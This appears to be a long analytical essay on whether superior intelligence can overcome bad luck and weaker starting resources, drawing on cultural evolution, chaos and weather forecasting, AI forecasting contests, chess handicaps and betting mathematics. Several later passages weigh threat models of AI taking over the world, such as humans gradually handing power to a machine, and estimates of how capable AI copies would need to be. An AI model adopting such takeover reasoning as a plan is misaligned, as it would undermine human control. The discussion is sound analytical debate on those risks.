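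A bow has many more features than a wheel with four weights. If it had ten features with 12 possible settings each, there would be about 62 billion combinations. The bow would be harder to understand, and searching at random would be hopeless, so bow-makers would have to start from a bow that works and change it a little at a time. In an earlier computer experiment by Derex and Boyd, people built virtual totem poles, which required making tools to make other tools. Boyd told Scientific American that the more complicated the task was, the more people gained from learning from others.

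### What Hadza bow-makers know

The students had about twenty minutes with an unfamiliar wheel. A Hadza man in northern Tanzania depends on bows for food and may make and use them all his life, so if anyone understands a traditional technology, he should.

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed Hadza bow-makers about how the parts of a bow affect its performance. These effects are hard to work out, because a change that makes the arrow faster may also make the bow vibrate more and shoot worse. According to Saral and colleagues' summary of the study, the bow-makers had a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary published with the study, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without "complete causal understanding".

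The word "complete" matters here, because modern engineers don't completely understand everything they build either. The bow-makers may also know more than they can put into words, as a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how. But the interviews make it unlikely that each generation works out the bow from first principles. The bow-makers could make good bows without being able to design them, because they had somebody to copy.

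Even people who could work everything out for themselves might not have time to. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd make this objection to Osiurak, who they think ignores how much time and energy people would need to acquire skills without learning from others. Stranded explorers, for example, could die before they acquired the skills to survive.

### Starving at Cooper Creek

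In April 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King reached their depot at Cooper Creek in central Australia, after walking almost to the north coast and back. The men who were supposed to wait for them had left that morning. The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers fish and cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. Then Burke fired a gun to drive some of them away, and the Yandruwandha stopped helping for a time.

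The explorers gathered nardoo, ground it and ate large amounts, but kept getting weaker. Wills wrote in his diary that he enjoyed nardoo but that it seemed to do him no good. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it probably removed most of the danger. Burke and Wills died within about ten weeks. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

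Joseph Henrich uses this and similar disasters in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people survive in difficult places mainly through inherited knowledge. Wills was a trained surveyor and astronomer with a large brain and a strong motive, but he starved where children were growing up healthy. Patel raised the argument with Scott Alexander in their podcast and wondered whether superintelligence looks like a fake idea if making sense of the world depends so little on intelligence and so much on experimenting and passing on the results.

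Alexander thought the comparison was unfair. The locals' ancestors had been in Australia for some 50,000 years, and he didn't know what task for a superintelligence would be equivalent to competing with that head start. He suggested sending a team of ethnobotanists, who study how people use plants, to find out which Australian plants are safe to eat, and thought they would surely need less than 50,000 years.

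He's right that the explorers had almost no time. To repeat 50,000 years of learning in ten weeks, they would have had to learn 260,000 times as fast as the Yandruwandha's ancestors. The true gap is smaller, because those ancestors didn't spend all those years on nardoo, and nobody knows how long they took to learn to prepare it. But Cooper Creek can show only that intelligence is a bad substitute for inherited knowledge over a few weeks, not how much sooner a cleverer people would have built up that knowledge.

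The ethnobotanists don't show this either. Alexander lets them bring "all the top technology", so they would arrive with chemistry, laboratories and a century of research on vitamins. Researchers needed that inherited knowledge to come up with the enzyme explanation for the explorers' deaths, which they published in 1994. A fairer test of intelligence would compare two peoples who start with nothing, one cleverer than the other. There is no historical example, but Henrich has modelled what might happen.

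### Why a large population can keep harder skills

In Henrich's 2004 model, N people in each generation try to learn a skill, such as making a bow, by copying the best person in the previous generation. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, through luck or insight.

Two numbers describe the learners. The first, α, is how far the most common result falls short of the person they copied, so it is larger for skills that are hard to learn. The second, β, measures how widely the results are spread. Henrich assumed that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the upper side. If the most common result is m, the chance that one learner ends up below some level x is

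F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)/β)).

The average of this curve is m + εβ, where ε is about 0.577. The chance that all N learners end up below x is this expression multiplied by itself N times, which works out as

F(x)ᴺ = exp(−exp(−(x − m − β ln N)/β)).

This is the same curve moved up by β ln N. So the best of N people is, on average, better than the average person by β ln N. The next generation copies that best person. Its most common result is lower by α, and its average is lower by α − εβ. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore

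β ln N − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln N).

If this is positive, the skill improves, and if it is negative, people gradually lose it. Skill stays the same when

N = exp(α/β − ε).

For a skill with α/β = 7, that is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. If β rises by a fifth, α/β falls to 5.83 and about 192 people are enough. The table gives other values, with α unchanged.

| Spread of results (β) | α/β | People needed to keep the skill |
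|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 14 | about 675,000 |
| A fifth smaller | 8.75 | about 3,500 |
| Starting value | 7 | 616 |
| A fifth larger | 5.83 | 192 |
| Twice as large | 3.5 | 19 |

Intelligence is only one of the things that can raise β. Clever learners who experiment with good ideas sometimes greatly outdo the person they copied, which makes β larger. Careless copying, odd materials and a taste for doing things differently also raise it, as long as some of the results turn out well. The failures do no harm in this model because nobody copies them.

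A general rise in intelligence might reduce α without changing β. If everyone's results improve by the same amount, learners fall less far short but the spread stays the same. Osiurak's students reduced α in this way when they filled in what they hadn't been shown. Cutting α by a sixth has the same effect on the number of people needed as raising β by a fifth. But good teaching and written instructions, which are accumulated knowledge, also reduce α. Intelligence may also help people recognise whom to copy, an ability Henrich assumes in his equation.

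### Did Tasmania have too few people?

Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians lost technology. The rising sea cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had unusually few kinds of tools, and lacked the boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets that mainlanders used. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but had largely stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago.

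In the model, N learners can keep a skill only if α/β is less than ln N + ε. That limit is 8.9 for 4,000 people and 11.2 for 40,000. A skill with a ratio of 10 would survive among 40,000 people who could learn from one another, but would slowly decay among 4,000 of them cut off by the sea, even if they remained just as intelligent. The real number of learners would have been smaller, because not everybody learns every craft.

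In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard, Richard Cosgrove and Wil Roebroeks object that the model works only under implausible conditions, such as everyone copying the best person in the whole population. Hunter-gatherers often learn from their parents. If every child copied one parent, however skilled, ln N would drop out of the equation and population size would stop mattering. More generally, the relevant number is roughly how many people a learner can choose from. Someone with forty possible teachers would learn about as well on an island of 4,000 people as on one of 40,000.

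Henrich's defenders answer that children start by copying their parents and later copy whoever does better. This is plausible for a craft such as bow-making, where people can see whose arrows hit, but less so for a craft where skill is hard to judge.

The evidence from real societies conflicts. Michelle Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Collard and others found no such pattern among hunter-gatherers elsewhere, whose tools seemed to depend more on the risks of their environment. Laboratory studies give Henrich more support. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such work, people accumulate more improvements in larger groups and in groups that are only partly connected. Partial contact probably helps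 because separate groups keep trying different things and can still borrow from one another.

The Tasmanian losses may also have other causes. In 1777, some Tasmanians refused fish, both raw and cooked, from James Cook's crew. That looks more like a taboo or a preference than a forgotten skill, and catching a few fish is not very hard. Bone tools may have gone out of use because people stopped needing the things they made with them. Tasmania is one island with a thin archaeological record, so it's a weak test of any theory about population size. Isolation and a small population probably made it harder to recover a skill once people had dropped it, whatever the reason.

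### How many extra people equal extra ability?

If the model is even roughly right, a larger population can make up for a small difference in ability, but making up for a large one takes far more people. A population whose β is a fifth smaller needs nearly six times as many people to keep the same skill. If its β is half as large, it needs about 1,100 times as many.

The same is true of progress. In a population of 6,160, ten times the minimum needed to keep the skill when α/β = 7, average skill rises by 2.3 units a generation, where one unit is the original β. Doubling the population raises this to 3.0. Increasing β by a fifth instead raises it to 4.2. Reaching 4.2 through population growth alone would take more than six times as many people.

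These figures depend on the long upper tail that Henrich assumed. Under his curve, a tenfold larger population raises the expected best result by about 1.8 standard deviations. Under an ordinary bell curve, going from 1,000 people to 10,000 raises it by only 0.6, so adding people would help even less relative to adding ability.

Greater ability also can't easily make up for a lack of numbers entirely. A learner with only one teacher to copy has an N of 1. For a skill with α/β = 7 to survive being passed down a line of single learners, β would have to be about twelve times as large. This is so hard because some skill is lost in copying, which wouldn't happen with a mind that could be copied exactly, as an AI system can.

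Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones but have never made a bow, even though there were perhaps a million of them in Africa a century ago. This doesn't prove that a large population is useless without human ability, because each young chimpanzee also has very few others to copy. Chimpanzees live in communities of a few dozen and seldom learn from their neighbours. We therefore can't tell whether limited ability or a shortage of teachers holds them back more.

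## Can a more intelligent agent overcome bad luck and a weaker starting position?

How many teachers a learner is born among is mostly luck, and a gifted learner can only partly make up for having few. Some of what looks like chance is unknowable, while some is only unknown to the people involved, and a good mind can do more about the second kind. Georg Elser, for example, couldn't have known that fog would make Hitler leave before his bomb went off that night. But he could have known that Munich is often foggy in November, and a plan that allowed for an early departure might have worked.

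Forecasters can separate the two with a little algebra. Suppose someone gives a probability f that an event will happen. Their penalty, called a Brier score, is the squared difference between f and what happens, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the best possible forecaster would give, using everything anyone could find out. The average penalty is then

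p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Nobody can reduce the first part of the penalty, but a better forecaster can reduce the second part, even to zero. If p is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 50 percent gets an average penalty of 0.25 and a perfect forecaster still gets 0.21, so perfect judgement removes only about a sixth of the penalty in this case.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather halfway through and typed in 0.506 where the computer had been using 0.506127. He expected the new run to match the old one. Instead, the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and within two simulated months the two runs no longer resembled each other. Scientists call a system chaotic if small errors grow like this.

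Errors double faster in the real atmosphere. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that useful forecasts reach about ten days ahead, and that starting data ten times as accurate would add up to five more. Cutting the starting error tenfold offsets about 3.3 doublings, so the error must double about every day and a half. Each extra day of forecast therefore needs data about 1.6 times as accurate, and an extra month would need data a million times as accurate.

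Even that is too hopeful, because errors in small things grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about one cloud can double within an hour or so and then spread to the storm around it. Lorenz argued in 1969 that measuring ever finer detail would therefore buy less and less time. In a simple version of his argument, each halving of the smallest detail we can measure buys only 0.63 times as much extra forecast as the previous halving. If the first halving buys a time T, then all the halvings anyone could ever make buy

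T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7T.

Most estimates put the final limit on forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks, but anyone can predict that next January in Munich will be colder than next July.

AI models have greatly improved forecasts within this limit. Google DeepMind trained GenCast, which it described in *Nature* in December 2024, on four decades of weather data. In forecasts of up to 15 days, GenCast beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of the 1,320 measures its makers checked, and it took minutes to run on one chip. In February 2025, the European centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one.

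Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported in 2025 that they could get useful forecasts beyond 30 days from GraphCast, an earlier Google model, by adjusting its starting data. But they chose the adjustments by looking at the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do. The adjusted data also helped a different AI model much less, so some of the adjustment must have made up for GraphCast's own faults. AI models may also be poor tools for testing how far ahead weather can be predicted. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors grew more slowly in one such model than in physical simulations, which would make the weather look more predictable than it is.

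### Pinball and the case against omniscience

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) argues that prediction fails even in a game with almost no complications. This answers anyone who suspects that a clever enough mind could find a way round the complexity of weather. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the piece for AI Impacts, which also published Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors.

He imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres wide. If the ball hits a disk slightly off its intended line, the curved surface sends it away at a slightly wrong angle, and the mistake widens as the ball crosses the gap. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least

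2L/R = 2 × 5/2 = 5.

An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows after 12 bounces to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum physics rules out an initial error much smaller than an atom.

A pinball player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would be unable to predict its path by the fourth bounce. Atomic accuracy, which is a million times better, would only triple the number of bounces the player could predict. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that returns to better information in a chaotic system are logarithmic. They suspect that human behaviour is partly chaotic too, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can be, and that this might make people harder to manipulate. But they say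 nobody knows whether the whole brain magnifies tiny disturbances in this way.

Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. Catching the ball also removes the accumulated error. A player who regains control after every second bounce limits the error's growth to about 25-fold.

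One reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, said that people would ask a very capable machine for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things, and that nobody would ask it for the predictions themselves. Another pointed out that whether a mind can be far better than humans is a separate question from whether it can know everything.

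These replies are right about plans. George Washington, for example, couldn't know when smallpox would reach his camps, but he didn't need to once his soldiers were immune. He could protect them only because he had months to do it and a method that already worked. Heninger's limit still matters for someone facing a surprise, who has neither the time nor a proven method.

### What Tetlock found about experts

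No equation gives the doubling time for errors about elections or wars, so the only way to find out how far ahead people can predict them is to collect forecasts and check them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about twenty years. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports his results for 284 experts, who made more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics. On average, they were about as accurate as random guessing and less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists had little advantage over well-informed amateurs, and experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big idea.

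An American intelligence research agency paid for a later tournament, which gave better results. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers between 2011 and 2015 and called the top 2 percent superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes Mellers's finding that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So a large part of what ordinary forecasters would have called chance was foreseeable.

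In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters scored higher than about 80 percent of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, only slightly above ordinary volunteers, who scored higher than about 70 percent. The best predictor of becoming a superforecaster was a person's commitment to revising their beliefs and improving, which was about three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. People can partly learn this commitment, as they can Bakewell's "improving attitude" to sheep.

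### AI against the best human forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a season of the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, had answered questions on topics such as oil prices, data-centre laws and an outbreak of hantavirus. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* confirms the top two places. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

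The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, though, and someone who finishes first among hundreds has usually been lucky as well as good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, describes a fairer comparison between ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus and the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100, so the result is best treated as a draw. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

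The professionals' lead over AI fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027, which now looks cautious, if anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute noted that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024.

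Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. In 2024 the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The company also suspected some AI systems of copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows entrants. One older model's answers had correlated with those prices at 0.994. Both complaints are fair, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer.

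*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, followed up the second complaint by checking whether entrants improved on the market price they had seen. Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse than the market, and none did clearly better after allowing for the number of tests. The top AI system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own basic models would have scored higher if they had repeated the price.

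These figures also roughly indicate how much a better mind could still foresee. On 57 market questions from 2024, the market's average penalty was 0.100 and the superforecasters' was 0.083. If that difference is real, at least 17 percent of the market's error was foreseeable, and an even better forecaster might have foreseen more. With so few questions, the true minimum could be anywhere from about 2 to 35 percent.

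AI's main advantage so far seems to be its capacity for work more than its insight. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says a system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic. Anyone who had the time and knew the language could have found them, so the system reduced ignorance rather than the role of chance.

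All these contests cover months, not years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists harder problems that remain open, including forecasting decades ahead and predicting a policy's effects. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Researchers can't rerun an election to check a forecast about cause and effect, so they are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Forecasts about AI have also gone badly. Earlier in the summer, top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures.

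### How small advantages add up

An agent that can foresee only slightly more than its rivals can still end up far ahead if it competes often enough, because luck mostly cancels out over many rounds while the advantage remains, as in the simulated careers. Suppose it has a 55 percent chance of winning any one contest, and the result of one contest doesn't affect the others. Its chance of winning most of them is 63 percent over 11 contests, 84 percent over 101 and more than 99.9 percent over 1,001.

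An agent with a smaller advantage needs many more contests to be likely to come out ahead. With a 51 percent chance of winning each one, it would need about 2,500 contests to have an 84 percent chance of winning most of them. That is about 25 times as many as it would need with a 55 percent chance, where its edge over an even chance is five times as large.

Inventors often get such tries. The Wright brothers lost almost nothing when a wing did badly in their wind tunnel. Elser, by contrast, had only one try. If everything depends on a single contest, an agent with a 55 percent chance of winning can't improve its odds by being patient. Patience also doesn't help if the contests aren't independent, for example when whoever wins the first gets the money, allies or reputation to win the rest.

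A loss that ends play is worse still. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of being killed in each round, it has only about a 0.6 percent chance of surviving 101 rounds. A cleverer agent that halves the danger in each round raises this to about 8 percent, which is far better but still means it will very likely die.

Starting resources matter because they let an agent survive its losses. Imagine two players who share 100 chips and bet against each other until one has them all. Let the abler player win each round with probability q = 0.55 and start with k chips. If they bet one chip at a time, the abler player's chance of winning everything is

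(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰), where r = (1 − q)/q = 0.818.

The last column of the table shows what happens if they instead bet as much as both can cover in every round.

| Abler player's chips at the start | Chance if both were equally able | Chance, betting one chip at a time | Chance, betting as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 87% | 14% |
| 50 | 50% | over 99.9% | 55% |

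A slightly abler player who starts with 10 chips against 90 will nearly always win if the stakes are low, but the advantage hardly helps if they are high. Low-stakes games are long, with the 10-chip game lasting about 770 rounds on average. The less able player's best hope is therefore to force a big bet early, which the abler player should try to avoid.

Real betting shows how hard it is to tell skill from luck. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is almost 16 doublings, far more than one lucky bet at even odds could produce. But it was also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people who lose their $35 don't make the news. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander acknowledges that another firm that claims to be beating the stock market could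 just be lucky, but he believes the claim, partly because the firm reported similar success on prediction markets.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long used handicaps to make games between unequal opponents interesting, such as having the stronger player start without a knight or a queen. These handicaps make chess one of the few settings where people can measure how much ability it takes to make up for lost resources.

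In the LessWrong post *When do "brains beat brawn" in chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested whether superior chess ability can make up for starting with fewer pieces. He was an ordinary amateur playing Stockfish, a chess engine that can beat any human from an equal start. He removed more and more of Stockfish's pieces until he won, so even its vast superiority at chess couldn't make up for every handicap.

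Grandmasters need a smaller head start. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, another top engine, five games to one when the engine started without a knight. This suggested that the best engines couldn't give up even one minor piece and still beat a very strong player.

Engines struggled partly because most of them choose moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. An engine without its queen then rates every move as losing and has no basis for choosing a tricky one. Developers of the engine Leela have since trained versions specially for starting a piece down. These versions avoid exchanging pieces and steer towards complicated positions where a human is likely to go wrong. LeelaQueenOdds, which plays without a queen, has beaten many strong amateurs and, in fast games, masters. People do much better against it when they have longer to think.

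Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9, which gives each side 39 points of material besides the king. LeelaQueenOdds starts without its queen, so it gives up almost a quarter of its material. It succeeded because it models human mistakes better than the engine titotal played, so one engine's losses at a given handicap may not show the limit for all engines.

Chess could exaggerate what intelligence can do. The rules never change and nothing is hidden, so an engine can practise millions of times in exactly the conditions it will meet. A general can't rehearse tomorrow's battle that way, and often doesn't know where the enemy is. A game of chess also lasts dozens of moves, which gives the more skilled player many chances to profit from small errors.

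Chess could equally understate how far intelligence can make up for a weaker start. A chess player can't recruit the other side's pieces, delay the game until reinforcements arrive or invent a new kind of piece. Cortés started with far fewer soldiers than the Aztecs and ended with an army almost entirely of allies. Outside chess, an agent with few resources can sometimes get more before the decisive contest, and how quickly it does so may matter more than how well it fights.

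### Situations no mind can win

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks people who fear superintelligence forget that some positions can't be won. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he compares such positions to the Kobayashi Maru, a *Star Trek* training exercise that no cadet can pass. He asks readers to imagine playing chess against an opponent who is a hundred times smarter than any human but has only a king and pawns, and says even a casual player would crush it. He is surely right, since the opponent would have 8 points of material against 39, a far worse handicap than a missing queen.

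Hoel's next example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies at the same time. He thinks great human players would consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late. He gives no test of this, so the 30 seconds are a guess. He also describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent has to defeat all of humanity. He says no strategy wins it reliably, because humanity has too many people and resources and is too chaotic to predict.

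The betting table seems to count against him, since a player with one chip in a hundred and a 90 percent chance of winning each round would win everything 89 percent of the time. But the table assumes that a player's chance of winning a round doesn't depend on how many chips each side has. In a war, the bigger side usually wins more of the battles because of its size. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of this during the First World War. In his model, if every soldier can fire at any enemy, an army's strength is proportional to the quality of its soldiers times the square of their number. An army outnumbered ten to one would need soldiers a hundred times as effective just to fight evenly.

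Lanchester also worked out what happens if soldiers can only fight one at a time, as in a narrow pass. An army's strength then depends on its numbers rather than the square of its numbers, so an army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers only ten times as effective. A clever commander can therefore reduce the disadvantage by looking for a pass, but the smaller army still loses if there isn't one or the enemy refuses to enter it.

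Hoel asks how an agent could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather. One of his readers answered that a plan doesn't need a forecast if it works in any weather. The same reader noted that Genghis Khan and Alexander, who came closest to conquering the world, both started out as princes. This supports Hoel's point about resources.

A second reader thought Hoel had assumed the wrong starting position. This reader thought people were more likely to hand over their decisions to a machine because it makes better decisions than they do, until they depend on it as they now depend on electricity. The machine would then have most of the power before anyone thought of it as an opponent. The Straits Times reports that customers of Mantic, another forecasting company, already use its AI when making trading decisions. They can still ignore its advice, but that would get harder if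 competitors who followed it kept making more money.

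## Would minds far above the human range escape these limits?

Studies of test scores, presidents and kings compare people with each other, and human brains share one design and differ little in size. That range may be too narrow to show what much greater intelligence could do. Among people who walk to work, walking speed probably explains very little about how far away they live, yet cars, at about ten times the speed, changed the shape of cities. So someone can accept that intelligence has modest effects among humans and still expect a superintelligence to have enormous effects.

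### Stretching the human evidence

Even a weak effect becomes large if it continues far enough. Suppose ability and success have a correlation of 0.3, and the same straight-line relationship holds at any level of ability. The expected success of a mind 20 standard deviations above the human average is then

0.3 × 20 = 6 standard deviations above average.

Only about one person in a billion is that successful, or roughly eight people alive today. So even if intelligence and success are only weakly correlated among humans, a mind far enough above the human range could still have a huge advantage.

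We can't use the calculation to predict what such a mind would achieve. IQ ranks people against one another, and the cleverest of eight billion people would be only a little over six standard deviations above average, so nobody knows what a score 20 standard deviations above it would mean. The line may also flatten if the best humans are already close to the best possible performance, or steepen if minds beyond a certain point can do something new.

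Grace denies that humans are nearly identical, at least in performance, and uses chess as her example. Chess ratings turn a gap of d points into the stronger player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 91 percent, and with a gap of 2,000 the stronger player practically always wins. Grace estimates the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. She puts the gap between amateurs and random moves at 400 to 2,800, a range she admits comes from guesses on an internet forum. On those figures, the human range covers about 40 to 80 percent of the distance from random moves to the world champion.

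Computers also took a long time to cross the human range in chess. By Grace's dates, they took about forty years to go from amateur play in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997. But Mac Hack, the first program to enter human tournaments, started competing in 1967, so the crossing may have taken thirty years. AI forecasters, by contrast, went from far behind human professionals to level with them in little more than a year.

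Chess is a poor measure of how much people differ in intelligence, though. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues pooled studies of chess players in 2016 and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning ability, so reasoning explains about 6 percent of the variation in skill. Much of the rest must come from practice and study. Grace's 2,000 points mainly show that similar brains can perform very differently after different training. That supports her view of accumulated knowledge, but it doesn't counter the objection that the human range of intelligence is narrow.

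Chess ratings above the human range are more informative. The best engines are rated around 3,600 on lists that compare computers with one another, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales don't match exactly, but the gap looks much smaller than the one between the best and worst humans, even though an engine examines millions of positions a second. Gains in chess performance therefore seem to level off above the human range.

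### Chimpanzees, leopards and gnats

Bostrom's argument from gorillas rests on a single case, in which humans dominate other apes. The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doesn't find the same pattern elsewhere. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards but don't control them, and leopards often kill chimpanzees. Christophe Boesch, who studied chimpanzees in Ivory Coast in the 1980s, thought leopards were the chimpanzees' main cause of death.

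Grace makes the same point by noting that elephants don't rule gnats. This example is weaker because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, whereas leopards and chimpanzees do meet, and the leopard's teeth then matter more than the chimpanzee's intelligence.

The post concludes that humans must have crossed some dividing line that chimpanzees haven't, and calls it "a genuinely open question" whether another line lies above humans. Several readers suggested that the human line was the passing on of knowledge, while others suggested weapons, or shelter and stored food. One quoted the writer David Chapman, who points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

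Chapman exaggerates, because long before anyone farmed, people had reached Australia and the Arctic, while chimpanzees never left the forests and woodlands of Africa. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas also died out after people arrived, though the climate may have contributed. But these early humans depended on spears, fire and warm clothes, which they had learned from others how to make, so their success fits the idea that passing on knowledge was what set humans apart.

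Henrich's model of how skills survive suggests how a modest difference in brains could create such a line. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. In the model, a small increase in ability can be enough for a population's skills to improve steadily instead of slowly decaying. After enough generations, a population that improves will have almost nothing in common with one that declines.

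One reader found this reassuring, arguing that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and since humans do, AI could only accumulate it faster and can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. But being faster, or having started earlier, can matter a great deal. The Aztecs accumulated knowledge too, and it didn't protect them from people whose ancestors had begun farming a few thousand years before theirs.

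Grace doubts that a small step beyond human intelligence would bring another enormous leap. Other people expect one because a small step separated humans from other apes. But some of the changes that set humans apart may have helped them communicate. If so, AI systems won't make the same gain again, because they already have human language.

### How much better than humans is it possible to be?

Headroom, the amount by which anyone could beat the best humans at a task, varies widely between tasks. Tic-tac-toe has none, since a careful child can already avoid losing. Grace guesses that forks are 95 percent as good as they could ever be. She also expects little headroom in weather forecasting, because chaos makes further improvement hopelessly difficult.

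A technology can also run out of room to improve. In 1769 the Newcomen engines near Newcastle turned 0.8 percent of their coal's heat into work. The best gas-fired power stations now manage about 64 percent, an 80-fold improvement. No engineer, however intelligent, could improve on that by even 1.6 times, because efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from when GPT-4 was a leading model, suggests that the more open-ended a problem is, the less room there may be above human ability. Computers multiply large numbers astronomically faster than people do, but their lead at chess is smaller, more like that of an assault rifle over a musket. When the essay appeared, they couldn't match a competent person at large software projects. The essay says this pattern might be temporary, and at least part of it was, because AI has since become much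 better at programming.

Contests are a special case because there is always a reason to want more ability. A lawyer who is slightly better than every opponent keeps winning. But the effect of greater ability on outcomes depends on whether both sides gain it or only one does. Grace points out that if extremely capable AI prosecutors face extremely capable AI defence lawyers, the results of trials may hardly change.

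Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied to this part of Grace's case that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are the parts of a living cell that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. They have helped to build everything from spider silk to human eyes, and they already exist in vast numbers, but people don't know which instructions would produce a useful machine. If finding those instructions is mainly a problem of thinking, a much better mind could gain great power over nature without first building an industry.

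AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives Soares some support. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, say this achieved in some ways what would have taken experimenters millions of years of combined work. But AlphaFold depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over about half a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that a predicted shape leaves out some of what matters for designing drugs.

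Grace argues that the usual case for an AI catastrophe should also apply to corporations, since they pursue goals and can do things no individual could, yet they haven't destroyed the world. Soares replies that humans can't "stack" into a superintelligent corporation. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after hearing suggestions from four strong players. Soares would expect that result, but the game lasted 62 moves and Kasparov found it extremely demanding, so the crowd evidently played much better than most of its members could have alone.

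### A society of copies

A mind that can copy itself could combine the work of many minds more easily than people do. Grace, who thinks individual intelligence explains little of humanity's success, accepts that the outcome would then depend on how much thinking the machines do in total. She thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

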